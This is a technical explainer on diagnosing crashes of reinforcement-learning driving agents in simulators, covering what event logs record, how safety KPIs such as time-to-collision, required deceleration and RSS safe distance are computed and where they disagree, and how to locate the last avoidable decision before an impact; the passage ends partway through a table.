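# Analysing crashes of reinforcement-learning driving agents from safety KPIs and event logs

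## What does a driving agent's event log record, and what counts as explaining a crash?

A driving agent is a computer program that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle, which in most research is simulated. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Such agents still crash, even after billions of steps of practice. After a crash, analysts work from the event log, the time-stamped record of the drive. They use it to compute safety KPIs (key performance indicators), which are numbers that indicate danger. One is time-to-collision, the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and course. The analysts then try to reach an attribution, the claim that a particular decision, component or circumstance caused the crash. How far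 they get depends on what the log records and on what they count as a cause.

### How the agent drives

At every time step the agent receives an *observation*, a list of numbers that describes its surroundings, and picks an *action*, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The simulator moves every vehicle forward by a fraction of a second and returns a *reward*. One drive, from its start to a goal, a crash or a time limit, is an *episode*. The learned rule that leads from observations to actions is the *policy*. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, a proposal for explaining the behaviour of such agents, write the policy as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. Training aims to raise the expected *return*,

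G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …,

which is the sum of the rewards from step t onward. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained agents of this kind with a design simple enough to serve as an example. The agents drive in *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024), a simulator that takes its roads, starting positions and goals from recordings of real traffic. Ten times a second, each agent chooses one of 7 accelerations, from −4 to 4 m/s², and one of 13 steering angles, which makes 91 possible actions. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal within about nine seconds and loses 0.75 for each collision and each departure from the road. On 10,000 scenes not used in training, the agents reached 99.81% of their goals,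 and 0.44% of the agents collided.

With these weights, an agent that collides once and still reaches its goal receives 0.25 before discounting, while an agent that never moves receives nothing. A drive with a collision can therefore score quite well, so a collision in a log does not by itself show that training failed to maximise the reward.

A conventional program might contain the line "if the gap is under ten metres, brake", and an engineer could check whether that line ran. The policy of Cornelisse and colleagues is a neural network with about 50,000 adjustable numbers. It uses the same numbers to compute an action from an observation whether the car is braking or overtaking, and none of them represents a reason for the action. Heinzmann, Shafaei and colleagues, in *A Framework for Safety Violation Identification and Assessment in Autonomous Driving*, call reinforcement learning the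 "blackest black box" in the field, since the developer can only tell the agent whether its actions were right or wrong. The agents in GPUDrive also draw each action at random according to the policy's probabilities, so a fatal swerve may have been the most probable action or one with a 2% probability.

### What the simulators write down

Simulators differ in what they log. *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* documents the values that MetaDrive, a research simulator, returns after each step. *Recorder* and *Recorder Binary File Format* describe a file that CARLA, an urban driving simulator, can use to replay a whole drive.

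| Field | MetaDrive, step information | CARLA, recorder file |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | Steering and acceleration, scaled to between −1 and 1 | Throttle, steering, brake, handbrake, gear |
| Agent's own speed | Yes, in km/h | Only with the additional-data option |
| Positions of other road users | Not among the default fields | Every vehicle and pedestrian |
| Reward | Per step and per episode | None |
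| Collision | True-or-false flags by kind of object | Identifiers of the two actors, given a collision sensor |
| How the drive ended | Flags for goal, leaving the road, time limit | None |
| Time | Number of steps so far | Elapsed time, frame by frame |
| Random seed | Scenario seed, alongside the termination flags | None |
| Agent's observation | Returned separately | None |

MetaDrive's default fields describe a single car. They record that it hit another vehicle and how fast it was going, but not where the other vehicle was, so an analyst cannot compute time-to-collision from them. The documentation encourages users to add their own fields. CARLA's file covers the whole scene but contains very little about the agent. It also lacks velocities and vehicle dimensions unless the user requests additional data when the recording starts. Without that data, an analyst must estimate speeds from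 successive positions and look up each car's size by its model name. Users who want the agent's observations must save them separately. According to CARLA's *Sensors and data*, every sensor reading carries a frame number and a simulation time, so users can match the observations to the recording.

Some log fields do not record what their names suggest. The reward function shown in MetaDrive's documentation for its standard environment sets "step_reward" before replacing the ordinary reward with the crash penalty of −5, so at the step of the crash this field contains the reward for moving forward. The cost function on the same page has no branch for pedestrians, although the page lists a cost for hitting them, so a cost of zero is not evidence that the car hit no pedestrians.

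In CARLA, only vehicles with a collision sensor report collisions, and the reporting vehicle is always listed as "Actor 1", so the order doesn't show which vehicle hit the other. The collision record in CARLA's source code contains an identifier, the two actors, and a flag for each showing whether it is the "hero", usually the vehicle under test. It has no field for impact speed or fault. One impact can also produce several entries because the physics engine runs several sub-steps within a frame, so counting entries can overstate the number of crashes.

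In highway-env, a small simulator of multilane roads, the program overrides the agent's actions after a crash with erratic steering and braking until the vehicle stops. If the log continues past the impact, its last rows pair the agent's actions with movements they did not cause.

The random seed, a single number that fixes the simulator's chance events, takes little space to store, and a run is hard to reconstruct without it. EnvPool tests its own version of highway-env by requiring two runs with the same seed and actions to match exactly. If a simulator meets this standard, the seed and actions can be used to recover much of what the log left out.

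### What the agent observed

The simulator's *state* is the full description of the scene at one moment. The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives, and logs usually preserve it far less well than the state. In the experiments of Cornelisse and colleagues, the agent receives the positions, speeds, headings and sizes of vehicles within 50 metres, for the current moment only. Vehicles further away appear as zeros. The observation doesn't identify parked cars as parked or indicate where other drivers intend to go.

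Suppose two cars are 60 metres apart and approaching each other, each at 15 m/s. An analyst computes a time-to-collision of two seconds from the state. The other car enters the agent's observation only a third of a second later, so for three or four steps the agent has no information about it to act on. The agent also lacks history, so it has only the current speed of the car ahead, even when an analyst can see from the log that the car has been slowing for a second.

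An analyst can only sometimes reconstruct the observation from the state. When more than 200 road points lie within range, GPUDrive gives the agent a random 200 of them, and the analyst can't identify which ones without the stored observation or the exact random sequence. The observation also depends on the viewing mode. Kazemkhani and colleagues describe one mode in which the agent perceives everything within a radius, which they call somewhat unphysical, one that imitates a laser scanner, and one that restricts the scan to a human-like cone. The same recorded positions can produce three quite different observations, so the log has to include the mode.

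Both formats in the table also omit the probabilities the policy gave to the actions it did not take, the version of the policy that was driving, and the goals of the other road users. The simulator version matters too. For PufferDrive, a newer simulator from the group behind GPUDrive, Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide* gives the default penalty for hitting a vehicle as −1.0, while Emerge Lab's *Simulator Guide* gives −0.5.

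### How a setting changes the record

GPUDrive lets the user choose how the simulator handles vehicles that have collided. Cornelisse and colleagues describe three options: ignore the collision, remove the agent, or stop it. This choice would apply if, for example, car A hit car B four seconds into a nine-second episode, with car C following behind.

If the simulator ignores the collision, A drives on. It may hit C a second later, collect another penalty, and still reach its goal, in which case the log shows two collisions and a success. If the simulator removes A, its entries end at second four and C passes over empty road, so the log shows one collision and no consequences. If the simulator stops A, C has to brake or steer around it, and any later crash between them is a result of the earlier one. Cornelisse and colleagues consider stopping the most realistic option, but they let agents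 continue in both training and testing.

Whether a collision ends the drive also affects the policy, so two agents trained in the same simulator can drive differently because of one line in a configuration file. If collisions bring penalties but don't end the drive, an agent that still acts at random early in training receives far more penalties than rewards and may learn to stay still. If a collision removes the agent, it rarely experiences some situations because it is removed before reaching them.

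Other simulators have their own rules for crashes and resets. MetaDrive ends an episode at a crash in its standard environment but not in its safety-research environment, where frequent endings would make training too hard. After a collision, the traffic simulator SUMO by default teleports the vehicle behind to the next section of its route, so the car appears to jump in the log. PufferDrive by default returns an agent to its starting position once it reaches its goal and deletes all the other agents. Emerge Lab warns that no vehicle collision can happen after that, so the absence of collisions in the rest of the episode is not evidence of careful driving. The crash count also depends on the measure. An agent that collides three times adds one to the count used for the collision rate and three to the count used for average collisions per agent.

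Emerge Lab lists PufferDrive's "collision_behavior" among the settings that the program reads but does not use, so the configuration file does not show which collision rule was in force. The vehicles' positions after the impact are a safer guide.

### Four meanings of "why did it crash?"

Suppose a driving agent runs into the back of a car that has just cut in front of it, and four people are asked why. One analyst says the agent kept accelerating for half a second after the other car began to move over. A second points to the narrow gap, a third says such manoeuvres were scarce in the training data, and a lawyer blames the driver who cut in. All four may be right, since they are answering different questions. The analysts identify a decision, a circumstance and a feature of training that led to the crash, while the lawyer identifies who was at fault.

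To answer the question about the decision, an analyst must identify a time step and an action. Event logs are better suited to this question than to the others, though most research has addressed other questions. Rachum and colleagues sorted the methods in three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning by what they explain. They counted 192 papers on the policy as a whole, 105 on why an agent chose a particular action, and only 11 on which time steps in an episode were critical for its outcome. That last topic is very nearly the same as the crash analyst's question.

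Analysts can identify the circumstances of crashes by comparing many drives. Heinzmann and colleagues let a reinforcement-learning agent drive 100 kilometres in CARLA and grouped its safety violations by type, severity and place. On roads without other traffic, 52 of its 71 violations occurred in one area of the map. An agent trained to imitate a human driver had all its collisions in the same area, which suggests that something about the place was difficult. The map does not show what made it difficult or which actions went wrong.

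Explaining how training led to a crash requires the training data rather than the log of the crash. Cornelisse and colleagues altered 13 scenes so that the goals lay behind the agents. The share of agents that reached their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%, and the share that collided rose from zero to 10%. The agents did worse because fewer than 2% of agents in the training data had to reverse or make a U-turn. Fifteen minutes of further training on the altered scenes brought the success rate back to 100%, which makes the diagnosis convincing.

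Measurements of speed and distance can't establish who was at fault in a crash without a rule about who should have given way. A driver can be blameless even if they had the last chance to prevent the crash.

Rachum and colleagues doubt that single crashes are the right thing to explain. They would rather explain recurring patterns of action, because an explanation of one episode may fit only the chance details of that episode. This is a good reason to check any attribution against other drives. But they define a pattern only by the probabilities of actions, not by the consequences. An agent may habitually follow other vehicles too closely and still crash for some other reason, which one can only find out from the individual log.

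### This action rather than which other?

The answer to any of the four questions depends on a comparison. Rachum and colleagues draw on work in philosophy and psychology according to which people ask "why P rather than Q?", not just "why P?". If someone wonders why one barn burned when the neighbouring barns did not, a cigarette in the hay explains the difference. Oxygen does not, even though the fire needed it, because the other barns had oxygen too.

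For a driving agent, Q is another action it could have taken. Suppose an agent is approaching a stationary car at 12 m/s and, from 20 metres away, brakes at 1.33 m/s² (one of the settings available in GPUDrive). It hits the car at about 9.5 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it after 18 metres, so the choice of gentle over full braking explains the crash. Braking at 2.67 m/s² would have taken 27 metres to stop it, and it would still have hit the car at about 6 m/s, so the choice of gentle over moderate braking explains only how hard the impact was.

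The comparison must also specify how long the alternative action lasts. Each decision in GPUDrive covers a tenth of a second, and in that time braking fully rather than gently changes the speed by less than 0.3 m/s. Changing a single step will seldom prevent a crash if the agent resumes its original behaviour at the next. Attributing a crash to "the decision at step 40" is therefore incomplete without the alternative action and what the agent would have done from step 41 onward.

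## What do the safety KPIs measure, and do they agree?

The agent in the example above was travelling at 12 m/s, 20 metres from a stationary car, so it had to brake at 3.6 m/s² or more to stop in time (its speed squared over twice the gap, 144/40). Engineers call this minimum the required deceleration, or DRAC (deceleration rate to avoid a crash). It is one of dozens of safety KPIs, the earliest of which researchers devised in the 1960s and 1970s to study human drivers. The KPIs give different numbers for the same positions and speeds, largely because they are based on different assumptions about what the road users will do next.

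### The formulas

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) reviews these measures, and most of the definitions below come from it. In the table, d is the gap in metres from the front of the following car to the back of the car ahead, v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and leader, and Δv = v_F − v_L is the closing speed. τ is a cut-off that the analyst chooses.

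| KPI | Formula | Unit | Assumption about the other road user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | d / Δv if Δv > 0, otherwise infinite | s | Keeps its speed and course |
| Time headway | d / v_F | s | None |
| Required deceleration (DRAC) | Δv² / (2d) if Δv > 0, otherwise 0 | m/s² | Keeps its speed and course |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | Second user's entry time − first user's exit time | s | None |
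| Time exposed TTC (TET) | Total time with TTC ≤ τ | s | As for TTC |
| Time integrated TTC (TIT) | Integral of (τ − TTC) over that time | s² | As for TTC |
| Safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) | Given below | m | Brakes no harder than a set limit |

For the agent approaching the stationary car, TTC and time headway are both 1.67 seconds. If the car ahead were driving at 10 m/s instead, the headway would still be 1.67 seconds, but TTC would be 10 seconds and the required deceleration only 0.1 m/s².

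The formula for required deceleration (DRAC) has a 2 in it because a car braking at a constant rate a uses up Δv²/(2a) metres of the gap before its closing speed Δv reaches zero. *AuthSim* (2025), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, includes the 2. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) and *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) leave it out, although both define the measure as the lowest deceleration that prevents a crash. Their formula gives 7.2 m/s² for the agent above, rather than 3.6. DRAC values from two programs may therefore differ by a factor of two, which can be checked in the code.

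Post-encroachment time applies where paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths overlap and another entering it. An analyst can compute it only after both have passed, so it can't be used as a warning, but it is well suited to analysing logs.

TET and TIT each summarise a whole drive. TET measures how long TTC stays below a threshold τ, while TIT also reflects how far below τ it falls, so the two can rank drives differently. Suppose τ is 3 seconds, and TTC stays at 2.5 seconds for two seconds in one drive and at 1 second for one second in another. The first drive has the higher TET (2 s against 1 s), but the second has the higher TIT (2 s² against 1 s²).

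The last row of the table comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that researchers at Mobileye and Intel proposed in 2017. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out the rule for following another car. The follower must keep a gap larger than

d_min = v_F ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_F + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_L² / (2B),

or larger than zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers during its response time ρ if, at worst, it spends that time accelerating at a. The third is the distance it then needs to stop with comfortable braking b. The last is the distance the leader covers in an emergency stop at rate B. Hasuo proves that a follower that has this gap, and begins braking at b within the response time, cannot hit the leader. A smaller gap doesn't mean that a crash will follow, only that the proof no longer excludes one.

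### Keep going, obey the rules, or do the worst

Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, examined 33 metrics published between 1967 and 2022. Twenty-two of them require a forecast of the other vehicle's motion. Ten are calculated as if it keeps its current speed, five as if it keeps its current acceleration or braking, and seven as if it does the worst it can. TTC, TET, TIT and DRAC are all in the constant-speed group. Time headway and PET need no forecast, because headway depends only on where the other vehicle is now and PET on where it actually went.

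Singh and colleagues count RSS among the seven worst-case metrics, but it is better described as assuming that the other driver behaves within the rules. The leader may brake suddenly, but no harder than a limit B, which depends on traffic law, local custom and the vehicles. Hasuo excludes, for example, a comet strike that stops the leader instantly. The rules also require other drivers not to cut in recklessly, so a collision with a car that does so is consistent with the proof.

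Some metrics ignore driving rules and consider only what the vehicles can physically do. MPrISM (Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric) assumes that the leader makes its most dangerous manoeuvre and the follower makes its best attempt to escape. Westhofen and colleagues describe worst-time-to-collision, which is the time to the earliest collision across all trajectories the two vehicles could take, so it is short whenever they are close together.

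An analyst can use the log to check whether the other vehicle did what the metric assumed. In one test drive that Singh and colleagues examined, MPrISM gave a short time to collision, but no collision took place. The calculation allowed the lead vehicle to brake at up to 6 m/s², whereas its actual braking never reached 1 m/s². The low value was correct given the braking the metric allowed, but an analyst who cited it as the cause of a later crash would be mistaking what the lead vehicle could have done for what it did.

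### Five metres apart at 30 m/s

Two cars travel in the same lane at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 5 metres apart. Their closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. TET and TIT stay at zero however long the cars drive like this.

Now the leader brakes, and the follower brakes equally hard 0.2 seconds later. Both need the same distance to stop once they start braking, but the follower first travels 30 × 0.2 = 6 metres at full speed. It had 5 metres to spare, so it hits the leader. The 6 metres are the same however hard the two brake, as long as they brake equally and come to a stop. The agents of Cornelisse and colleagues act ten times a second, so 0.2 seconds is two decisions.

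The KPIs still understate the danger just after the leader starts to brake. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², then when the follower begins, the gap is 4.84 metres and the closing speed is 1.6 m/s. TTC has fallen from infinity to 3 seconds. The required deceleration is 0.26 m/s², because it is calculated as if the leader will hold a steady 28.4 m/s. To stop behind a leader that keeps braking, the follower would need about 8.1 m/s². Braking at 8 m/s², it hits the leader about three seconds later at a closing speed of 1.6 m/s, so a log that records impact speeds would show a minor collision.

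Time headway does show the danger in advance, because at 0.17 seconds it is shorter than the follower's delay. The definition matters here too, since Singh and colleagues measure time headway to the leader's front bumper and call the version in the table "gap time". With a leader 4.5 metres long, their headway would be 0.32 seconds, which looks longer than the delay.

RSS also flags the case as unsafe. With Hasuo's example values (ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s², B = 8 m/s²), the safe distance is 70 metres. The three sets of values that Singh and colleagues tested give safe distances from 6.4 to 119 metres, all above 5 metres. A worst-case forecast alone is not enough to flag the case, however. MPrISM allows the follower no response time. If both cars have equally good brakes, it assumes the follower can match the leader's braking from the first instant, so it counts the pair as safe.

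### Crossing paths and sideswipes

The TTC formula in the table applies to one car following another. For other encounters, analysts project both vehicles forward and look for the moment they meet. If the program represents each vehicle as a point, it will usually find no meeting at an intersection. Westhofen and colleagues explain that the two paths may well cross, but the points are very unlikely to reach the crossing at the same instant.

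Suppose two cars, each 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, approach a crossing at right angles at 10 m/s. The centre of one is 20 metres from the crossing point and the centre of the other is 23 metres from it. The centres arrive 0.3 seconds apart, so TTC is infinite if the cars are treated as points, yet they collide after just under two seconds. TTC predicts this collision if the cars are treated as rectangles. But if the second car starts 27 metres away, it enters the area where their paths overlap 0.05 seconds after the first has left. TTC is then infinite for rectangles too, and only PET, at 0.05 seconds, shows how close the cars came.

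One-dimensional TTC can miss a sideswipe in another way. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, simulated a lorry with a semitrailer cutting in on a car in CARLA. Both vehicles followed scripted movements, so no learned policy was involved. In one run they collided after 18 seconds. TTC at first indicated a collision, but from about 16.4 seconds it was infinite because the car was no longer going to hit the back of the trailer. The formula does not include the trailer's sideways movement, which caused the crash.

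A two-dimensional TTC adds that movement. The program calculates when the vehicles would touch lengthwise and when they would touch sideways. It keeps each time only if the vehicles would also overlap in the other direction at that moment, then takes the smaller of the times it has kept. An earlier version assumed that both vehicles point the same way. Behera and colleagues allowed for different headings and for the bend between lorry and trailer. Their measure correctly classified 14 of 15 sideswipes, compared with 7 for the earlier version. The earlier version predicted a collision in all 15 cases but made errors in the type and timing. For rear-end collisions, the extra geometry brought no clear gain.

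*Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) similarly extends required deceleration, measuring the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would avoid a collision. This is still zero for the two cars at 30 m/s because they are not on a collision course.

### How far do 33 metrics agree?

Singh and colleagues also tested the metrics on two sets of recorded driving data. They tested 51 variants of the 33 metrics because many metrics contain adjustable values, such as a car's maximum braking. HighD contains ordinary traffic on German motorways and no collisions. VICE comes from test-track trials in which seven vehicles, six of them commercial models with driver assistance, faced imminent crashes. The analysis includes 1,366 VICE incidents, of which 117 were collisions. Neither data set involves an agent trained by reinforcement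 learning.

Seconds, metres and pass-or-fail verdicts can't be compared directly, so the study compares rankings. A numerical metric ranks any two recorded moments by risk, or ranks them as equal. The agreement index of two metrics is the share of such pairs that they rank the same way. Suppose two cars are 10 metres apart at the same speed in one moment, and 40 metres apart and closing at 10 m/s in another. The second moment is riskier by TTC (4 seconds against infinity), but the first is riskier by distance, so this pair would lower the index. For pass-or-fail metrics, the index is the share of moments with the same verdict.

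The average over all pairs of metrics was 0.650, with a standard deviation of 0.262. The averages for the separate groups varied widely:

| Type of metric | HighD (motorway traffic) | VICE (test track) |
|---|---|---|
| Number for each moment | 0.516 | 0.663 |
| Pass or fail for each moment | 0.734 | 0.924 |
| Number for each incident | – | 0.666 |

Two unrelated rankings without ties would agree on half of all pairs, so 0.516 is a poor result. However, some of the disagreement comes from how the index treats ties. TTC is infinite whenever a car is not closing on its leader, so all such moments are tied, and the index counts a pair as a disagreement when one metric ties it and another ranks it.

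The figure of 0.924 is less impressive than it looks. For one of the test vehicles, MPrISM classed 1.2% of moments as unsafe, and a rule based on a TTC below three seconds classed 16.5% as unsafe. Two metrics with these rates would agree on at least 82% of moments even if they never classed the same moment as unsafe.

The choice of metric can also change which vehicle ranks worst. Singh and colleagues give results for five of the seven vehicles. Car 7 had the most collisions per distance driven and the largest share of unsafe moments under RSS. Car 5 ranked worst under the TTC rule. Car 6 ranked worst under a statistical method that estimates how likely a vehicle is to leave a set of safe states, although it collided far less often than the other two. Car 4 had no collisions, yet its share of moments below the TTC cut-off (15.3%) was close to Car 7's (16.5%).

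Analysts therefore can't swap one metric for another and expect to find the same dangerous moments or reach the same verdict on an agent. Singh and colleagues add that agreement with established metrics is weak support for a new one, since the established metrics don't agree among themselves. But metrics can disagree without any of them being wrong. TTC and headway differ for the two cars at 30 m/s because TTC measures whether they are on course to collide, while headway measures how much time the follower has to react. In other cases, a metric is used outside the conditions it covers. A United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping agreed very poorly with the other metrics on HighD, but the version tested covers only speeds below 60 km/h, and the comparison treated every faster car with a vehicle ahead as unsafe.

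The study covers only one car following another on a straight road. It leaves out PET, which requires crossing paths, so its figures can't be applied to intersections or sideswipes.

### Combined scores and conflict probabilities

Indicators that disagree can be combined, but Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* that the combination keeps the assumptions of each indicator. They also point out that the same value can mean different things in different situations. A TTC of three seconds may be dangerous at motorway speed but harmless in a cooperative lane change, and a PET of two seconds is not unusual among cyclists.

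Their alternative is to learn from recorded traffic how close road users normally come in a given situation, and to treat unusual closeness as a conflict, meaning an encounter that risks ending in a collision if nobody changes their movement. The result is the probability of a conflict, not of a crash, and it depends on the situation as well as the distance. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) presents the group's later model, GSSM, which builds on the same idea.

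Islam and Das (2026), in *HERMES*, estimate such a probability for a whole scene. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian and thereby endangers a third person, they treat this as one event. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, their neural network detected 95.7% of conflicts at one signalised intersection and 91.5% at a similar one where it had not been trained. These were again conflicts in ordinary traffic, not crashes.

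According to *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026), surrogate scores of this kind mostly reflect their own assumptions, because researchers have not calibrated them directly against observed collisions. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does compare several scores with collision records, using four-second stretches of driving from DeepAccident, an accident-prediction benchmark. It also introduces a new score, FutureRisk. The calculation starts with the time a driver would need to avoid a crash, which is the sum of a reaction time, the closing speed divided by the available braking, and a margin. A neural network can change the central value of this estimate by at most a factor of two. A separate part of the network estimates when a collision or hard evasive manoeuvre will occur. FutureRisk is roughly the probability that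 this event happens before the needed time has passed, with a further learned correction of limited size.

The first column of results below shows the probability that a randomly chosen stretch with a collision has a higher risk score than one without. Random guessing would give 0.5. The second column shows, for stretches without a collision, the rank correlation between the risk score and the hardest braking or swerving by either party.

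| Score | Telling collisions from non-collisions | Ranking evasive manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | 0.529 | 0.363 |
| GSSM, without retraining | 0.567 | 0.070 |
| TTC from the recorded movements | 0.646 | 0.006 |
| PET | 0.667 | −0.093 |
| TTC from projected movements, two-dimensional | 0.685 | 0.274 |
| FutureRisk | 0.793 | 0.276 |

RSS came last in the first column and first in the second. FutureRisk showed the same trade-off when Luo and colleagues removed the part of its training that concerned the timing of critical events. The score became better at recognising collisions (0.821) but much worse at ranking evasive manoeuvres (0.082). There may be no single score that is best for both purposes. Unlike GSSM, FutureRisk also had the advantage of training on DeepAccident. Its score rises with the number of vehicles nearby, so it is suitable only for comparing drives through the same scene.

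TTC computed from recorded movements missed a recorded collision, even though it uses the vehicles' actual movements. The program checked for overlap only at separate frames and found none in any of the 41 frames. The absence of overlap in a log therefore doesn't prove that the vehicles never touched.

Researchers use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, to estimate the likelihood of a crash from near misses. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the procedure. The analyst collects the TTC values of many conflicts, fits a curve to the most dangerous ones, and extends it to a TTC of zero, which is a crash. The area under the curve beyond that point gives the crash probability, even when the data contain no crashes. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reports that Anis and colleagues used this approach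 with measurements from automated vehicles to estimate short-term crash risk on roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

The method could estimate how often an agent would crash over many drives, but it can't show why a particular crash happened. It also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the conflicts in the sample. An agent that habitually follows 5 metres behind another vehicle at 30 m/s produces no low TTC values until that vehicle brakes. If the vehicle ahead seldom brakes in the sample, the estimate will be too low.

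## How is a crash traced to a decision?

To explain a particular crash, an analyst starts at the impact and works backwards through the log to the point where the agent could still have prevented it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Put positions, actions and sensor readings on one time axis.
2. Find the first contact and set aside everything after it.
3. Compute the KPIs for each time step, going back from the impact.
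4. Find the unavoidable moment, the first moment from which no physically possible manoeuvre prevents the crash.
5. Find the last avoidable decision, which is the agent's last choice before that moment.
6. Compare the action the agent took with the others it could have taken.

*ACAV* (2024) presents a program that does something similar with crash recordings from Apollo, Baidu's automated driving system. Apollo has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning rather than a single learned policy, and the modules publish messages at different rates. The program therefore divides a recording into frames of 0.08 seconds. If a module published nothing during a frame, the program copies that module's previous message. It then works backwards from the crash and removes stretches in which the car was not near a junction, crossing, stop sign or other road user. This cut one recording from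 17 seconds to 4.

In that recording, the car overtook a vehicle at a junction because it had failed to predict the path of a second vehicle. By the time it predicted that path correctly, it was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres from the second vehicle. It correctly decided to yield but still crashed. An analyst who looked only at the last decision before the impact would have found nothing wrong with it. *ACAV* attributes the failure to yield to a lack of time and space. From 39 km/h, a car stops in 7.3 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s², but needs 14.7 metres at 4 m/s², so whether this explanation is right depends on how hard the car could brake and how the second vehicle was moving.

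The program found possible causes in 93.64% of 110 recordings, usually more than one per crash. In a further 1,206 recordings, the researchers had planted a fault in Apollo, so they knew the cause. The program identified causal events in 96.44% of the crashes caused by prediction faults and 85.73% of those caused by planning faults. An agent with a single neural network has no separate modules to examine, so an analyst has to work from the agent's actions.

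### An agent that never brakes

Suppose an agent drives at 25 m/s, 60 metres behind a car that holds a steady 10 m/s, and never brakes. The gap shrinks by 15 metres every second, and the agent hits the car after 4.0 seconds.

| Time | Gap | TTC | Required deceleration | Required sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 4 s | 1.9 m/s² | 0.25 m/s² |
| 1 s | 45 m | 3 s | 2.5 m/s² | 0.44 m/s² |
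| 2 s | 30 m | 2 s | 3.75 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| 3 s | 15 m | 1 s | 7.5 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| 3.5 s | 7.5 m | 0.5 s | 15 m/s² | 16 m/s² |

If the agent can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 15²/(2 × 8) = 14.1 metres of the gap to slow to the other car's speed. The gap shrinks to that length 0.94 seconds before the impact, so the agent can avoid the crash if it starts braking by 3.06 seconds. At 6 m/s² it needs 18.75 metres and must start braking by 2.75 seconds.

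Suppose the agent makes decisions at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The last decision that could have prevented the crash is the one at 3 seconds if the analyst assumes the stronger brakes, and the one at 2 seconds if the analyst assumes the weaker brakes. The agent behaved identically in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about the brakes.

Published assumptions about maximum braking deceleration vary a good deal. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) use 8 m/s². They inserted images of pedestrians and parked cars into real camera recordings to test whether six driving models would react, and most reacted weakly. Excluding the cases that braking at 8 m/s² could not have prevented barely changed the results, so these cases do not explain the poor performance. With the 4 m/s² available in GPUDrive, braking in the example would have to start by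 2.13 seconds to prevent the crash.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a method for generating collisions in simulation, uses a simpler rule that assumes braking at 6.5 m/s². The rule classes a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in a window before it, the car had at least 5 metres to the side or more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres ahead, where v is the car's speed. This formula gives the distance needed to stop completely, as if the car ahead were stationary, which is 49.6 metres at 25 m/s. In the example, the gap is longer than this only until 0.7 seconds. If the window covered the last three seconds and there was no space to the side, the rule would class the crash as unavoidable, although braking at 6.5 m/s² would have prevented it if started by 2.85 seconds.

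The brakes also take time to act. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues, 2023) calculates the latest time to brake or steer behind a slower car. In its model, braking builds up at a constant rate to its maximum. If braking takes 0.4 seconds to reach 8 m/s², the latest time to brake in the example falls from 3.06 to 2.87 seconds, so the decision at 3 seconds comes too late.

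A clock error can have the same effect. If the time stamps on the agent's positions are off by a tenth of a second, the gap is off by 2.5 metres, and the calculated limit becomes 2.90 or 3.23 seconds, depending on the direction of the error.

### Time-to-manoeuvre and time-to-react

The agent could also have steered around the car. Westhofen and colleagues define *time-to-manoeuvre* as the longest a driver can wait before starting a particular manoeuvre and still avoid the collision. If the manoeuvre can no longer prevent the collision, the time-to-manoeuvre is minus infinity. The usual versions are time-to-brake, time-to-steer and time-to-kickdown. Kickdown means accelerating hard, for example to clear a junction before another car arrives. *Time-to-react* is the largest of these values, since the driver needs only one manoeuvre that works.

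For two cars in the same lane with no sideways movement, their formula for the required sideways acceleration reduces to

a_lat = (w₁ + w₂) / TTC²,

if the cars are in line with each other and w₁ and w₂ are their widths. With two cars 2 metres wide, this is 4/TTC², which gives the last column of the table above. At 8 m/s² the agent can wait until 3.29 seconds before steering. At the start of the log, its time-to-brake is therefore 3.06 seconds, its time-to-steer 3.29 seconds and its time-to-kickdown minus infinity, so its time-to-react is 3.29 seconds.

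Steering can still prevent the crash here after it is too late to brake, because the cars are closing quickly. The time needed for braking is proportional to the closing speed, but the time needed to move 2 metres sideways does not depend on it. If braking and steering can each provide 8 m/s², braking can be left later than steering when the closing speed is below about 11 m/s.

The next table shows how the assumptions change the answer for an agent that decides once a second and one that decides ten times a second.

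| What the car can do | Unavoidable from | Last avoidable decision, 1 per second | Last avoidable decision, 10 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 2.13 s | 2 s | 2.1 s |
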